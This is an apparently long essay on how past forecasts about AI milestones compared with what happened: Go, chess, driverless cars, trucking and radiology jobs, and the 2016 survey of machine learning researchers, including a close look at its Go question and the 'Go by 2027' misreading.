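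A few people did expect a quick win. At an AI conference in 2015, Brundage asked Michael Bowling, who had led work on a program that essentially solved a form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take. Bowling said five years at most. Alex Champandard, a game AI specialist, recalled a meeting of experts at about that time who generally agreed that Google or a similar company could speed up progress if it made a concerted effort. These remarks show that experts were divided, but not that such views were common, because Brundage collected them after the Fan result, when people were more likely to remember the forecasts that had turned out well.

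### Forecasts for the Lee Sedol match

On 22 December 2015, Adrian's question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) opened on Metaculus, a website that combines its members' forecasts. AlphaGo had beaten Fan ten weeks earlier, but the members did not know. They gave a 30% chance of a win in 2016, according to *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), and raised it to 90% after DeepMind announced AlphaGo's victory on 27 January. The 30% forecast has a squared error of 0.49, which is poor, but it is far from a prediction that a win was a decade away. If the chance had stayed at 30% every year, the median date would have been about the end of 2017.

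Experts mostly still expected Lee to win in March. In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program Chinook solved draughts (checkers) in 2007, said he would bet on the human, though AlphaGo might catch up "within a year or two". He was thinking of chess, where Deep Blue began beating grandmasters regularly in 1989 and took another eight years to beat Kasparov. Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance. Toby Manning, who had refereed Fan's match, had expected Fan to win that match too.

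Lee himself said in January that he was confident of winning "at least this time" (Dunham, *Man vs machine*). On 22 February he predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1, but thought that in a year or two the result would be very hard to guess. He expected to win because he judged from the October games that AlphaGo was slightly weaker than he was, and he thought it had not had enough time to improve (Youkyung Lee, *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*, 2016). On 8 March, the day before the first game, he told reporters that he was a little nervous and might not get the score he had predicted (The Korea Times, *Lee Se-dol confident about beating AlphaGo*, 2016).

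Lee's prediction was reasonable for the program he had studied. His rating was around 3,500 and the October version's was about 3,100. A player with a 400-point lead wins roughly nine games in ten, or four or five games in a match of five. By March the program's rating was about 3,700, so Lee could expect to win about one game in five, and he won one.

Amateurs made the same mistake. In a poll discussed in *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* (Uberdude, 2016), 80 of 113 voters picked Lee, 23 picked AlphaGo and ten thought it too close to call. The true split was probably even more lopsided, because some people seem to have voted late. After the match, Uberdude congratulated seven people for predicting 4–1 to AlphaGo, but the final tally shows twelve.

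Forecasting platforms did better. On the eve of the match, Metaculus gave AlphaGo a 64% chance of winning and Good Judgment Open gave it 65%. Brundage was also more accurate than most of the Go world. In his blog post *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (27 February 2016), he plotted AlphaGo's rating against the number of GPUs, extended the line to allow for the longer thinking time in Seoul, and reached about 3,500, Lee's level. DeepMind was also improving the program itself, so he thought AlphaGo had "a very good chance" of winning.

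After two games, opinion swung too far the other way. The 73 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* gave him only a 25% chance. Despite Lee's defeats, Ke Jie still thought he would probably beat AlphaGo himself. An article from UBC cites a Chinese news report of 10 March in which he put his chance at 60–70%. Nobody can check that estimate, because the version he played 14 months later was about 1,100 points stronger.

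### Method or hardware

Brundage argued in the same post that AlphaGo was less of a leap than it appeared. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project and far more computing power than any earlier Go program had reported, so nobody should have expected the trend set by small teams with less computing power to hold. *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* largely disagrees about the hardware, saying the larger network of machines improved AlphaGo only marginally. It also says the program contained no "genuinely novel insights or breakthroughs".

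DeepMind's tests help to settle this, because Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo with parts of the program removed and with different numbers of chips.

| Player | Hardware | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with simulated games only | 48 CPUs | 1,457 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 CPUs | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo, complete | 48 CPUs, 1 GPU | 2,181 |
| AlphaGo without the value network | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2,416 |
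| AlphaGo, complete | 48 CPUs, 2 GPUs | 2,738 |
| AlphaGo, complete | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2,890 |
| Fan Hui | | 2,908 |
| AlphaGo, complete | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3,140 |

About 230 points correspond to one amateur rank on KGS. On the eight-GPU machine, AlphaGo without the value network was already about two ranks stronger than Crazy Stone, and the value network added two more. So roughly half of the lead came from a technique that was public in December 2014, and the other half came from one that DeepMind had not published and no earlier Go program had done well. The magazine was right that neural networks, self-play and tree search already existed, but a working value network for Go was new.

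Tree search still mattered too. Brundage mistakenly wrote that AlphaGo beat all existing programs even without it. The version that beat them still used tree search and lacked only the simulated games. The policy network playing without search was rated 1,517, well below Crazy Stone.

Brundage's point about hardware is strongest for the single-GPU version of AlphaGo, which was only about one rank better than Crazy Stone. But a second GPU added more than two ranks, and the single-GPU version may have been unusually weak because 40 parallel searches had to share one chip. A small team could have obtained a machine with 48 CPUs and two GPUs, although training the networks also took 50 GPUs for about a month. Crazy Stone could not use GPUs, and much of the extra hardware was useful only because of the new method, so the credit cannot be divided cleanly between hardware and method.

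Going from 8 GPUs to 176 added only 250 points, or about one rank, which fits the magazine's description of a marginal gain. The extra hardware may still have decided the match with Fan, because the single-machine version was rated almost the same as he was and would have had about an even chance in each game. However, Fan's rating on this scale is based on only ten games. AlphaGo gained another 600 points by March, so without the large cluster the first win over a professional would probably have been delayed by months rather than years.

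Brundage also wondered how much of AlphaGo's strength came from its large collection of human games. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero became much stronger than AlphaGo without using any.

Forecasters could hardly have seen the growth in computing power from the past results of Go programs, because almost none of it had reached those programs before DeepMind took an interest. *On AI and Compute* reports OpenAI's finding that the computing power used in the largest AI projects had doubled every three and a half months since 2012. At that rate it grows more than a thousandfold in three years, while ordinary improvements in chips would give only a three- or fourfold increase. The experts at Champandard's meeting had the right idea when they asked what would happen if a large company tried, which made their forecast as much about investment as about Go.

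### How far AlphaGo was ahead of the trend

The ratings also give a rough measure of the jump. Fan was about four ranks above Crazy Stone in 2015, and Lee was about seven above it. If programs had kept gaining one rank a year, they would have caught up with Fan in about 2019 and with Lee in about 2022. By this measure, AlphaGo was three or four years ahead of the trend when it beat Fan and about six years ahead when it beat Lee. On the same trend, Coulom's implied date of 2024 for beating a professional would have been about five years too late even without the jump.

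The answer changes if the trend starts later. Zen was 5 dan on KGS in 2012 and still only 6 dan when DeepMind ran its tests in 2015. At that pace, programs would not have caught up with Fan until the late 2020s, and Coulom's forecast was, if anything, optimistic. Brundage accepted that Yamashita would probably have changed his date because of the slowdown if he had redone his calculation in 2015.

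The longer record favours the faster trend. Grace estimated that programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level, from some time before 1987 to 2017. Up to 2015 they had climbed about 35 ranks in at least 28 years, or at most 1.25 a year. That average includes the long stall around 2000, so slow progress after 2012 was not a strong reason to expect ten more years of slow progress. Programs took nearly three decades to get from beginner to strong amateur, then passed the whole range of professionals in about two years.

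### How much "ten years" meant

Part of the error may come from treating a casual figure as a forecast. In January 2016, DeepMind wrote in its paper that beating even one professional had seemed at least a decade away. That same week its co-founder, Demis Hassabis, told reporters that many researchers had expected a win over a top player in another "five or 10 years", as Rosen reported in *Machine trumps man in strategy game Go*. Beating a top player is much harder than beating one professional, yet it was expected no later and perhaps sooner. In its story on Lee's February press conference, the Associated Press said that the Go community had expected to wait a few generations. These estimates can't all describe a single consensus, and "ten years" looks more like a round number for "not soon" than a forecast.

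An early win may be only modest evidence against a forecast that vague. Suppose someone has a median of ten years and thinks the event equally likely in every year until it happens. This implies about a 7% chance per year, and a 10% chance within the 18 months between Coulom's remark and Fan's defeat. Coulom's "maybe" fits this looser reading. AlphaGo's win would be strong evidence against someone who was confident of a date between 2022 and 2026, and it contradicts anyone who meant "at least" ten years.

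## Forecasts that expected chess and self-driving vehicles too soon

The best-known forecasts about Go put the computer's win too late. Early forecasts about chess put it too soon, in one case by about thirty years. Most of the dates that company executives gave in the 2010s for driverless cars were also too early.

### A chess champion within ten years

On 14 November 1957 the economist Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech in Pittsburgh that he had written with the computer scientist Allen Newell. The printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), predicted that a digital computer would be world chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, 29½ years after the forecast's deadline of November 1967.

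Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the evidence Simon and Newell offered. One program could find proofs of mathematical theorems, another could play a fair game of checkers, and several had been programmed with "the rudiments of chess". The mathematician Richard Bellman wrote to the journal to object. According to Simon and Newell's *Letter to the Editor* (1958), he complained that their predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist.

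The forecasters had almost no record of progress to work from. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) reports that programmers could not get a machine to follow the rules of chess until 1958, and that no program matched an average tournament player, rated about 1500, until 1966. In *ROBOT* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec charts the rise in chess programs' ratings from 800 in 1956 to just over 2700 in 1997, or about 46 points a year. Programs would have had to gain about 190 points a year to meet the deadline.

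### The Levy bet

In August 1968 John McCarthy, an AI professor at Stanford, lost a game of chess to David Levy at a cocktail party in Edinburgh. Levy was the reigning Scottish champion, and he later forecast that humans would stay ahead of programs at Go until about 2035. McCarthy said that a program would be able to beat Levy at chess within ten years, and Levy offered to bet him £500 that he was wrong. Levy and Newborn (1982) recall in *The Levy Bet* that the party's host, Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet. Two more researchers joined later, which more than doubled the stake, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *David Levy*.

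Until 1977 Levy saw no point in a formal match because no program was good enough, as he explained in a passage quoted in Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. He played Chess 4.7, running on a mainframe, in Toronto in August and September 1978. According to Chess Programming Wiki, he drew the first game, won the next two and lost the fourth. He then won the fifth to take the match 3½–1½. Three of the four men who had bet against him paid promptly. The fourth, Ed Kozdrowicki, had still not paid in February 1979, when Levy complained about it in a computer chess newsletter.

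Levy won a second bet, for five years, by beating the program Cray Blitz in 1984. In 1989 he lost 4–0 to Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, so McCarthy's forecast was about 11 years too early. McCarthy's target was much easier than Simon and Newell's, since Levy was never close to being world champion.

Levy also bet on a small part of chess, the endgame in which one side has a king, rook and pawn and the other a king and rook. In 1974 he bet the programmers of CHAOS $100 that they could not make it play this ending perfectly within a year. A year later the programmers paid him, having never started the work. In 1977 he made a similar bet with the Soviet programmer Vladimir Arlazarov. He lost about a year later and owed Arlazarov a case of Scotch.

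Levy had been thinking about how hard it was to teach a program to play the ending. Ken Thompson, a programmer who heard him say in 1974 that computers would never manage it, realized that a computer could do it without being taught. With so few pieces on the board, it could calculate the right answer for every position in advance and then look it up.

### Extending the trend

In 1986 Levy extrapolated from the ratings of chess programs between 1967 and 1985 and predicted that programs would reach world-champion level in 1994, according to *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), an online discussion. His forecast was three years too early. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted 1998, one year too late, based on how many moves ahead a program would need to look to play like a champion and how soon computers would be fast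 enough.

Hsu and colleagues, who built Deep Thought, made the most detailed calculation. Looking one move further ahead, counting each player's move separately, added about 200 rating points and multiplied the number of positions to examine by about six. They planned a machine at least 1,000 times as fast as Deep Thought, which would see log 1,000 / log 6 = 3.9 moves further and so gain about 770 points. They rounded this to 800, which would put the machine 500 points above Kasparov's best rating. They thought the added speed and other improvements would allow it to beat him "perhaps as soon as 1992".

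The forecast was five years too early, mostly because the machine took longer to build than expected. In 1997 Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second, about 270 times as many as Deep Thought but short of the planned billion. By the same formula, this speed should still have put it about 320 rating points ahead of Kasparov and earned it about five points out of six. It scored 3½, which corresponds to a lead of about 60 rating points. Six games are too few to measure strength well, but the result suggests that each extra move of search was worth less against the champion than against weaker players.

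Forecasters who relied on judgment disagreed far more. At the 1982 North American Computer Chess Championship, Monty Newborn, a computer scientist, predicted that a program would become world champion within five years, while Thompson said it would take more than 20 and some people said it would never happen. The most common answer was around 2000. In 1984, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the top player.

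A 1989 poll at the world computer championship in Edmonton covered 43 computer scientists and strong players. Phelps and Whitley give the mean answer as 2005 and the median as apparently 2000. The mean leaves out anyone who answered "never", which makes the group look more optimistic than it was. Feng-hsiung Hsu of the Deep Thought team answered 1994. Levy answered 2014, which was 17 years too late, although the forecast he made in 1986 by extending a trend had been three years too early.

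Robert Hyatt, who wrote Cray Blitz, answered 2000 in that poll. By March 1993 he had moved his estimate to between 2010 and 2020. He had spent a couple of years trying to get his program to judge whether a passed pawn, one with no enemy pawns in its way, was a strength or a burden. A strong player could usually tell, but his program could not search far enough to find out. The problem was real, but Deep Blue still won four years later. Like Rémi Coulom with Go, Hyatt knew the obstacles in his own program better than almost anyone, and they may have made him too pessimistic.

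Kasparov was even more confident. In January 1988, a reporter asked him whether a computer could defeat any grandmaster before 2000, and he answered, "No way". Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later. Kasparov also said, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" in an interview reprinted in Chess History's *Chess and Computers*.

Not all insiders had become cautious. The newspaper column *‘Deep Thought’ in chess* reported in February 1989 that Hans Berliner, whose machine was Hitech, expected a successor to Deep Thought to be stronger than Kasparov within three years. His forecast was about five years too early.

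### What Deep Blue's win settled

Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½, becoming the first computer to beat a reigning world champion in a match under standard tournament conditions (IBM, *Deep Blue*). Many forecasts over the previous forty years had expected such a win too early. But Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) wrote in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that most of the computer chess community had not yet expected it when it happened. Kasparov had won the previous match in February 1996 after losing the first game, and most experts thought he would score at least four points out of six in the return match.

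Schaeffer and Plaat did not think the result proved that Deep Blue was the better player. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn, and he lost the sixth in 19 moves after a well-known blunder in the opening. Levy (1997) placed Deep Blue among the world's top four players, along with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand. Top players kept drawing matches against programs until 2003. In late 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2, after which few people doubted that computers were stronger.

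Someone who wanted proof of superiority could therefore choose 2006 over 1997, and the choice matters more than it did for Go.

| Made | Forecaster | Implied date | Measured to Deep Blue, 1997 | Measured to Deep Fritz, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | By 1967 | 30 years too early | 39 years too early |
| 1982 | Newborn | By 1987 | 10 years too early | 19 years too early |
| 1982 | Thompson | After 2002 | At least 5 years too late | Held |
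| 1986 | Levy, from the trend | 1994 | 3 years too early | 12 years too early |
| 1989 | Edmonton poll, mean | 2005 | 8 years too late | 1 year too early |
| 1989 | Levy, own guess | 2014 | 17 years too late | 8 years too late |
| 1990 | Hsu and colleagues | 1992 | 5 years too early | 14 years too early |
| 1990 | Kurzweil | 1998 | 1 year too late | 8 years too early |
| 1993 | Hyatt | 2010–2020 | 13–23 years too late | 4–14 years too late |

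The three forecasts based on trends in ratings or computing speed missed 1997 by one to five years, closer than most of the guesses. If the target is 2006 instead, the Edmonton poll was closer than all three. The trend forecasts were most accurate for when a program could win a match against the champion, which is how most people in the 1993 discussion understood the question.

The errors also changed direction over time. A forecast made in 1957 could be up to 39 years too early, while one made in 1993 could be at most four years too early. Either could be too late by any number of years. Even if forecasters' attitudes had stayed the same, the later forecasts would have included more late errors and fewer large early ones.

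Don Wedding, a participant in the 1993 discussion, made separate forecasts for when the champion would lose a single game and a match. He correctly predicted 1996 for the game, but he predicted 2020 for the match, which the champion lost only 15 months after the game.

### Driverless cars

A chess program has to win only one scheduled match, with its programmers nearby, while a driverless car has to cope with traffic every day and its makers also need permits, factories and customers.

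SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 4 car drives itself without supervision, but only within limits such as a mapped part of a city or good weather. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person can. Executives who promised "self-driving cars" in the 2010s often did not say whether they meant Level 4 or Level 5.

| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
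|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people can experience self-driving cars within five years | Public trial with safety drivers in April 2017; driverless rides open to the public in October 2020 |
| August 2016 | Ford | Ride-hailing cars without steering wheels, in high volume, by 2021 | Missed; Argo AI, the company developing Ford's system, closed in 2022 |
| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars within five years | Missed by a wide margin |
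| October 2016 | Elon Musk, Tesla | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Missed |

Brin's forecast was correct if it included cars with an employee ready to take the wheel. Otherwise, it was three years too early. Google's sister company Waymo opened its driverless service in 2020, but only in some suburbs of Phoenix. By late 2025, Waymo was running driverless taxis in parts of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. These are all Level 4 services, so they do not fulfil a promise of cars that can drive anywhere.

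Zimmer's forecast was about market share, and it missed by far more. Cars at Level 4 or above provided an estimated 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in the last quarter of 2024, three years after his deadline. The estimate comes from *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the Forecasting Research Institute's interview with Dan Mayland, a superforecaster (someone chosen for a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts).

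Mayland expected the share to double every year, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The median expert on the institute's panel expected 7.3% in 2027, which requires the share to triple every year. At Mayland's rate, driverless cars would not provide half of all trips until about 2032, and probably later, because growth usually slows as a technology spreads. Zimmer's forecast would then be more than ten years too early if Lyft follows the rest of the market.

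Mayland thought his forecast was lower than the experts' because he gave more weight to regulation and other practical barriers. Companies have to build the cars, pay for them and satisfy a new set of rules in each city. An accident could also turn regulators against the industry. If the share doubles every year, a single year without growth halves every later figure in the forecast.

Accidents had already had this effect on one company. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another vehicle had hit her. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024. By contrast, a chess program that blunders loses only a game, and its owners can enter it in another match the next day.

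### Truck drivers

The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers included a more careful forecast about driving, for which AI Impacts asked when it would be feasible for machines to do a truck driver's job.

| | By 2021 | By 2026 | By 2036 | By 2066 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probabilities framing | 10% | 50% | 90% | Not asked |
| Fixed-years framing | Not asked | 50% | 75% | 95% |

The median answers for truck driver put even odds at 2026 in both framings. It was the only one of the four named occupations for which the two framings produced the same even-odds date, though their answers for 2036 still differed.

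In spring 2025 the company Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston in trucks with no driver, though it soon put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request. Besides driving motorway routes like this one, truck drivers check and secure loads, back into unfamiliar loading bays, and work on city streets and in snow. In its notes on the survey, AI Impacts warned about this difference between a task and an occupation, saying that the occupation "math researcher" should take longer to automate than the narrow task of "math research".

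Driverless freight on selected routes does not meet the survey's standard, which covers the whole occupation. But missing a date that was given even odds is not a serious error, and the forecast of a 10% chance of success by 2021 had a good score of 0.01. The researchers were much better calibrated about driving than the executives, who gave deadlines without probabilities and had an incentive to impress investors and customers.

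### Radiologists

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton confused a task with an occupation in a better-known forecast. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

If "do better" means finding disease in certain kinds of image, he was partly right. In a Swedish trial with more than 80,000 women, radiologists who used AI to read mammograms found at least as many cancers as pairs of radiologists working without it, and did 44% fewer readings. However, the trial covered only one kind of scan, and radiologists still made the final decisions.

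The forecast was wrong as career advice. Besides reading scans, radiologists decide which scans a patient needs, discuss results with other doctors and perform procedures such as biopsies. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that the radiology staff at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, had grown by 55% since Hinton's remark. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

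## The 2016 survey of AI researchers and what it asked about Go

In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked hundreds of machine learning researchers for forecasts with written definitions and probabilities. Their Go question was about when a computer would beat the best players after no more practice than those players have had. This is harder than simply winning, which AlphaGo had done against Lee Sedol about seven weeks before the first answers came in. Several articles have cited the survey as showing that experts expected computers to win at Go in about 2027, but the researchers were never asked when that would happen.

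### Who answered

Grace and colleagues invited everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They contacted 1,634 authors, and 352 (21%) responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016. Most respondents worked in universities. The questionnaire took about 12 minutes. The invitation did not mention its subject, so that people with strong views about the future of AI would not be especially likely to take part.

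To check whether respondents were typical, Grace and colleagues compared them with a random sample of 399 authors who had not replied. They called the differences small, but those who had not replied averaged 4,528 citations and 11.1 years in the field, compared with 2,741 citations and 8.6 years for respondents. The survey therefore somewhat under-represents established researchers. This may not matter much, because neither citations nor seniority predicted when respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task. Grace and colleagues did not report a similar check for Go or the other narrow tasks.

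Where respondents had studied made a bigger difference. On the same question about every task, those with undergraduate degrees from North America gave median dates nearly three times as far away as those with degrees from Asia, after adjusting for seniority, citations, gender and framing. Respondents seem not to have known how much they disagreed. According to AI Impacts, more than half of those asked thought their view differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher's.

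### The question about Go

The survey covered 32 narrow milestones, and each respondent was asked about four of them, chosen at random. If all 352 people had answered four questions, each milestone would have had about 44 answers. The actual numbers ranged from 24 to 52, and 42 people answered the question about Go.

The survey asked researchers when it would be feasible for an AI system to defeat the best Go players while "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". It credited Lee Sedol with 50,000 games, a total that would take four or five games a day for thirty years.

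Other questions in the survey had similar limits. One was about recognising a new object after seeing one picture of it, and another was about outperforming novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of play. AI systems were clearly worse than people in these areas too. The first program to play Atari games well had needed hundreds of hours of practice.

The answers suggest that most respondents noticed the limit. Those asked about fixed years gave a median chance of 10% that the task would be feasible within ten years. That answer would make little sense if the task were simply to beat the best players, since AlphaGo had just done so publicly.

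### The answers as dates

Respondents answered in years from the time of the survey, so the dates below are counted from the end of May 2016, the middle of the survey period.

| Forecast | Chance | Years from the survey | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10% | 3.5 | Late 2019 |
| Fixed probabilities | 50% | 8.5 | Late 2024 |
| Fixed probabilities | 90% | 19.5 | Late 2035 |
| Fixed years | 10% | 10 | Mid-2026 |
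| Fixed years | 25% | 20 | Mid-2036 |
| Fixed years | 60% | 50 | Mid-2066 |
| Aggregate forecast | 50% | 17.6 | Early 2034 |

The two groups gave very different forecasts. The typical respondent asked about fixed probabilities was 90% sure that the task would be feasible within 19.5 years, while the typical respondent asked about fixed years gave it a 25% chance within 20. The second group wasn't asked when the chance would reach 50%, but if it rises steadily between their answers for 20 and 50 years, it reaches 50% after about 41 years, in 2057. That is about 33 years later than the first group's median date.

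Some of this gap may be due to chance. If the 42 respondents split evenly, each group had only 21 people. With a group that small, a roughly 95% confidence interval for the true median runs from the sixth-lowest answer to the sixth-highest. AI Impacts gives only the medians, so readers cannot tell how wide that range is.

### From three answers to one curve

The figure of 17.6 years comes from turning each person's three answers into a curve and averaging the curves. It was not the median answer of either group.

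For each respondent, Grace and colleagues used a gamma distribution, a standard way to describe waiting times. It has two adjustable numbers. The shape, k, controls how slowly the probability builds up at the start, and the scale, θ, stretches the curve over a longer or shorter period. The probability that the wait will end at about time t is proportional to

t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

Adding up these probabilities from zero to t gives F(t), the chance that the task is feasible by then. If a respondent gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for times t₁, t₂ and t₃, the program looks for the values of k and θ that make

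(F(t₁) − p₁)² + (F(t₂) − p₂)² + (F(t₃) − p₃)²

as small as possible. With three answers and only two adjustable numbers, the curve usually misses the answers slightly.

Two invented respondents, Ana and Ben, give answers that match the medians for Go. Ana gives a 10% chance within 3.5 years, 50% within 8.5 years and 90% within 19.5 years. A gamma curve with k = 2.5 and θ = 4 fits her answers well, with chances of 12%, 49% and 92% at those times. Ben gives chances of 10%, 25% and 60% for 10, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 34 has chances of 10%, 24% and 60% at those times.

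The aggregate forecast is the average height of the curves at each date.

| Years from the survey | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 4% | 13% |
| 10 | 58% | 10% | 34% |
| 20 | 92% | 24% | 58% |
| 50 | Nearly 100% | 60% | 80% |
| Years to reach 50% | 8.7 | 40.2 | 15.3 |

The average curve reaches 50% after 15.3 years, when Ana's curve is at 82% and Ben's at 18%. Averaging their two median dates would give about 24 years. The average curve reaches 50% sooner because Ana's high probability at that point offsets Ben's low one. The real figure of 17.6 years differs from 15.3 because it comes from 42 people's curves, which varied much more than these two.

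Neither Ana nor Ben forecast 15.3 years. The blogger Scott Alexander (2017) made a similar point in *SSC Journal Club* about the survey's headline forecast for when machines would outperform people at everything. He wrote that "these averages are deceptive", because some respondents were practically certain it would happen before 2035 and others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100. An average curve is still a reasonable basis for a bet if you don't know whom to believe, but the median of 17.6 years for Go does not mean that researchers agreed on a date around 2034.

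The paper gives the fixed years as 10, 25 and 50, but AI Impacts lists 10, 20 and 50 for the narrow tasks, and the occupation questions in its *2016 ESPAI questions printout* also use 20. This discrepancy affects the results only if the fitting program also used 25. In that case, it treated every 20-year answer as a 25-year one, which would make the aggregate dates slightly too late.

### How much the framing changed the answers

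Each respondent saw only one framing, so the effect of framing has to be estimated by comparing groups. Grace and colleagues did this for the question about outperforming people at every task, using a regression that adjusted for region, seniority, citations and gender. The median predicted wait was about 29% shorter when respondents were given fixed probabilities than when they were given fixed years. The uncertainty was large, with a plausible range from a 1% reduction to nearly half.

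The difference for Go was much larger. Its wait was 8.5 years under fixed probabilities, about 80% shorter than the 41 under fixed years. Thirteen tasks had a median of less than ten years under fixed probabilities, which should mean a better than even chance within ten years. Under fixed years, only four of the 13 were given a better than even chance. Go's chance was the lowest of the 13 at 10%, and the next lowest was 25%.

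AI Impacts found the same effect in earlier tests on people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, so it is not limited to AI researchers. Levermore had doubted that the effect was consistent, based on a sample of ten tasks. The medians for all 32 tasks help explain why the two accounts differ. For some tasks, a date given under fixed probabilities is exactly 10, 20 or 50 years away, so its probability can be compared directly with the answer under fixed years.

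| Chance under fixed probabilities | Tasks that can be compared | Average chance for the same period under fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 9% |
| 50% | 17 | 43% |
| 90% | 16 | 63% |

At even odds, the two groups' answers were fairly close. The fixed-years group gave a lower chance for eight of the 17 tasks, the same chance for six and a higher chance for three, which is about what Levermore saw. At 90%, the answers differed widely, and the fixed-years group gave a lower chance for 14 of the 16 tasks. In a typical case, telephone banking, the other group was 90% sure that machines could do it as well as people within ten years, while the fixed-years group put the chance at 40%.

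The framings differ mainly in how sure people appear to be, and less in the date they consider most likely. People asked when an event will be 90% likely have to name a date, and may choose one too close to their date for 50%, while people asked for the chance within ten years can stay near the middle of the scale. Go is unusual because the two groups also disagreed strongly about when it would be 50% likely.

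Round numbers may have added to the confusion. When the survey fixed the probabilities and asked for years, the median answer for a 50% chance was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks. These included playing all Atari games better than professional testers, running a 5-kilometre race faster than the best human runners, and working out the physical laws of a virtual world. These tasks have little in common, so they are unlikely to all be equally far away. Coulom and others had also given ten years for Go, and in both cases the figure may have meant little more than "not soon".

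A third difference in wording had an even bigger effect. Some respondents were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others were asked the same about every occupation. The aggregate median was 45 years for tasks and 122 years for occupations. Machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the second answer should not be later than the first. Alexander thought this made it hard to argue that the experts had a strong opinion at all. That is fair for such distant and abstract events, but narrow tasks are easier to picture, and respondents were more consistent about when those tasks would have a 50% chance of being achieved.

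### Where "Go by 2027" came from

Soon after the paper came out, Robotics Law Journal's *Oxford AI Predictions* (2017) reported that the experts had predicted AI would be better than humans at Go "by about 2027", and added that AI had taken two years rather than 12. InsideHook repeated the date and used it to show that experts are fallible.

According to AI Impacts' *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI*, MIT Technology Review's article on the survey warned readers about forecasts of 40 years, because a career lasts roughly that long and the figure may therefore mean "after I retire". Robotics Law Journal's article makes the same unusual argument, so it is probably a reprint of MIT Technology Review's. Business Insider also reposted the MIT Technology Review article. The blog Human Cusp wrote that AI had surpassed people at Go much faster than the researchers predicted. AI Impacts' summary of New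 Scientist's coverage mentions no forecast for Go.

The claim contains two mistakes besides the date. It leaves out the limit on training games, which changes the task being forecast. It also places the survey in 2015, probably because the two conferences took place that year. The second mistake makes the first more believable, because "when will AI beat the best Go players?" would have been a sensible question in 2015, but by May 2016 researchers knew the answer.

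The year is harder to explain. Counting from 2016, the paper's median of 17.6 years gives 2034, and the fixed-probabilities median of 8.5 years gives 2024 or 2025. However, the paper gives 2027 for driving a truck, and its median of 11.4 years for composing a Top 40 song falls in the same year. Someone may have read the wrong line of the chart, but this is a guess.

Journalists could have found the limit in the paper's appendix. Lubin's *Experts Predict When A.I. Will Beat Humans In Everything*, written while the survey was still new, copied the full question from there, along with the median of 17.6 years. Both match the final version of May 2018, so Grace and colleagues did not add the limit as a correction after the press got it wrong. ZDNet also explained the limit, according to AI Impacts.

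The paper's chart probably contributed to the confusion. Grace and colleagues included only milestones they thought a short label could describe accurately. They labelled this one "Go (same training as human)", which puts the limit on training in brackets, where it is easy to miss.

The mistake matters because it makes the survey look like evidence that experts' forecasts for Go were about ten years too late. Remarks that people such as Coulom and Levy made before AlphaGo are some evidence that forecasts were too slow, but the survey adds none, because it did not ask its 352 respondents whether they had expected AlphaGo's win.

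### Whether anyone has met the limit

Levermore found no public example of a system that had done the restricted task by February 2023. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether any system has done it since. The published training records show how far DeepMind's programs were from the limit.

| Training | Games | Multiple of Lee's 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The human games that AlphaGo studied | 160,000 | 3 |
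| AlphaGo Zero's first three days | 4.9 million | 98 |
| AlphaGo's October 2015 version, all stages | About 31 million | About 630 |
| The survey's estimate for AlphaGo | 100 million | 2,000 |

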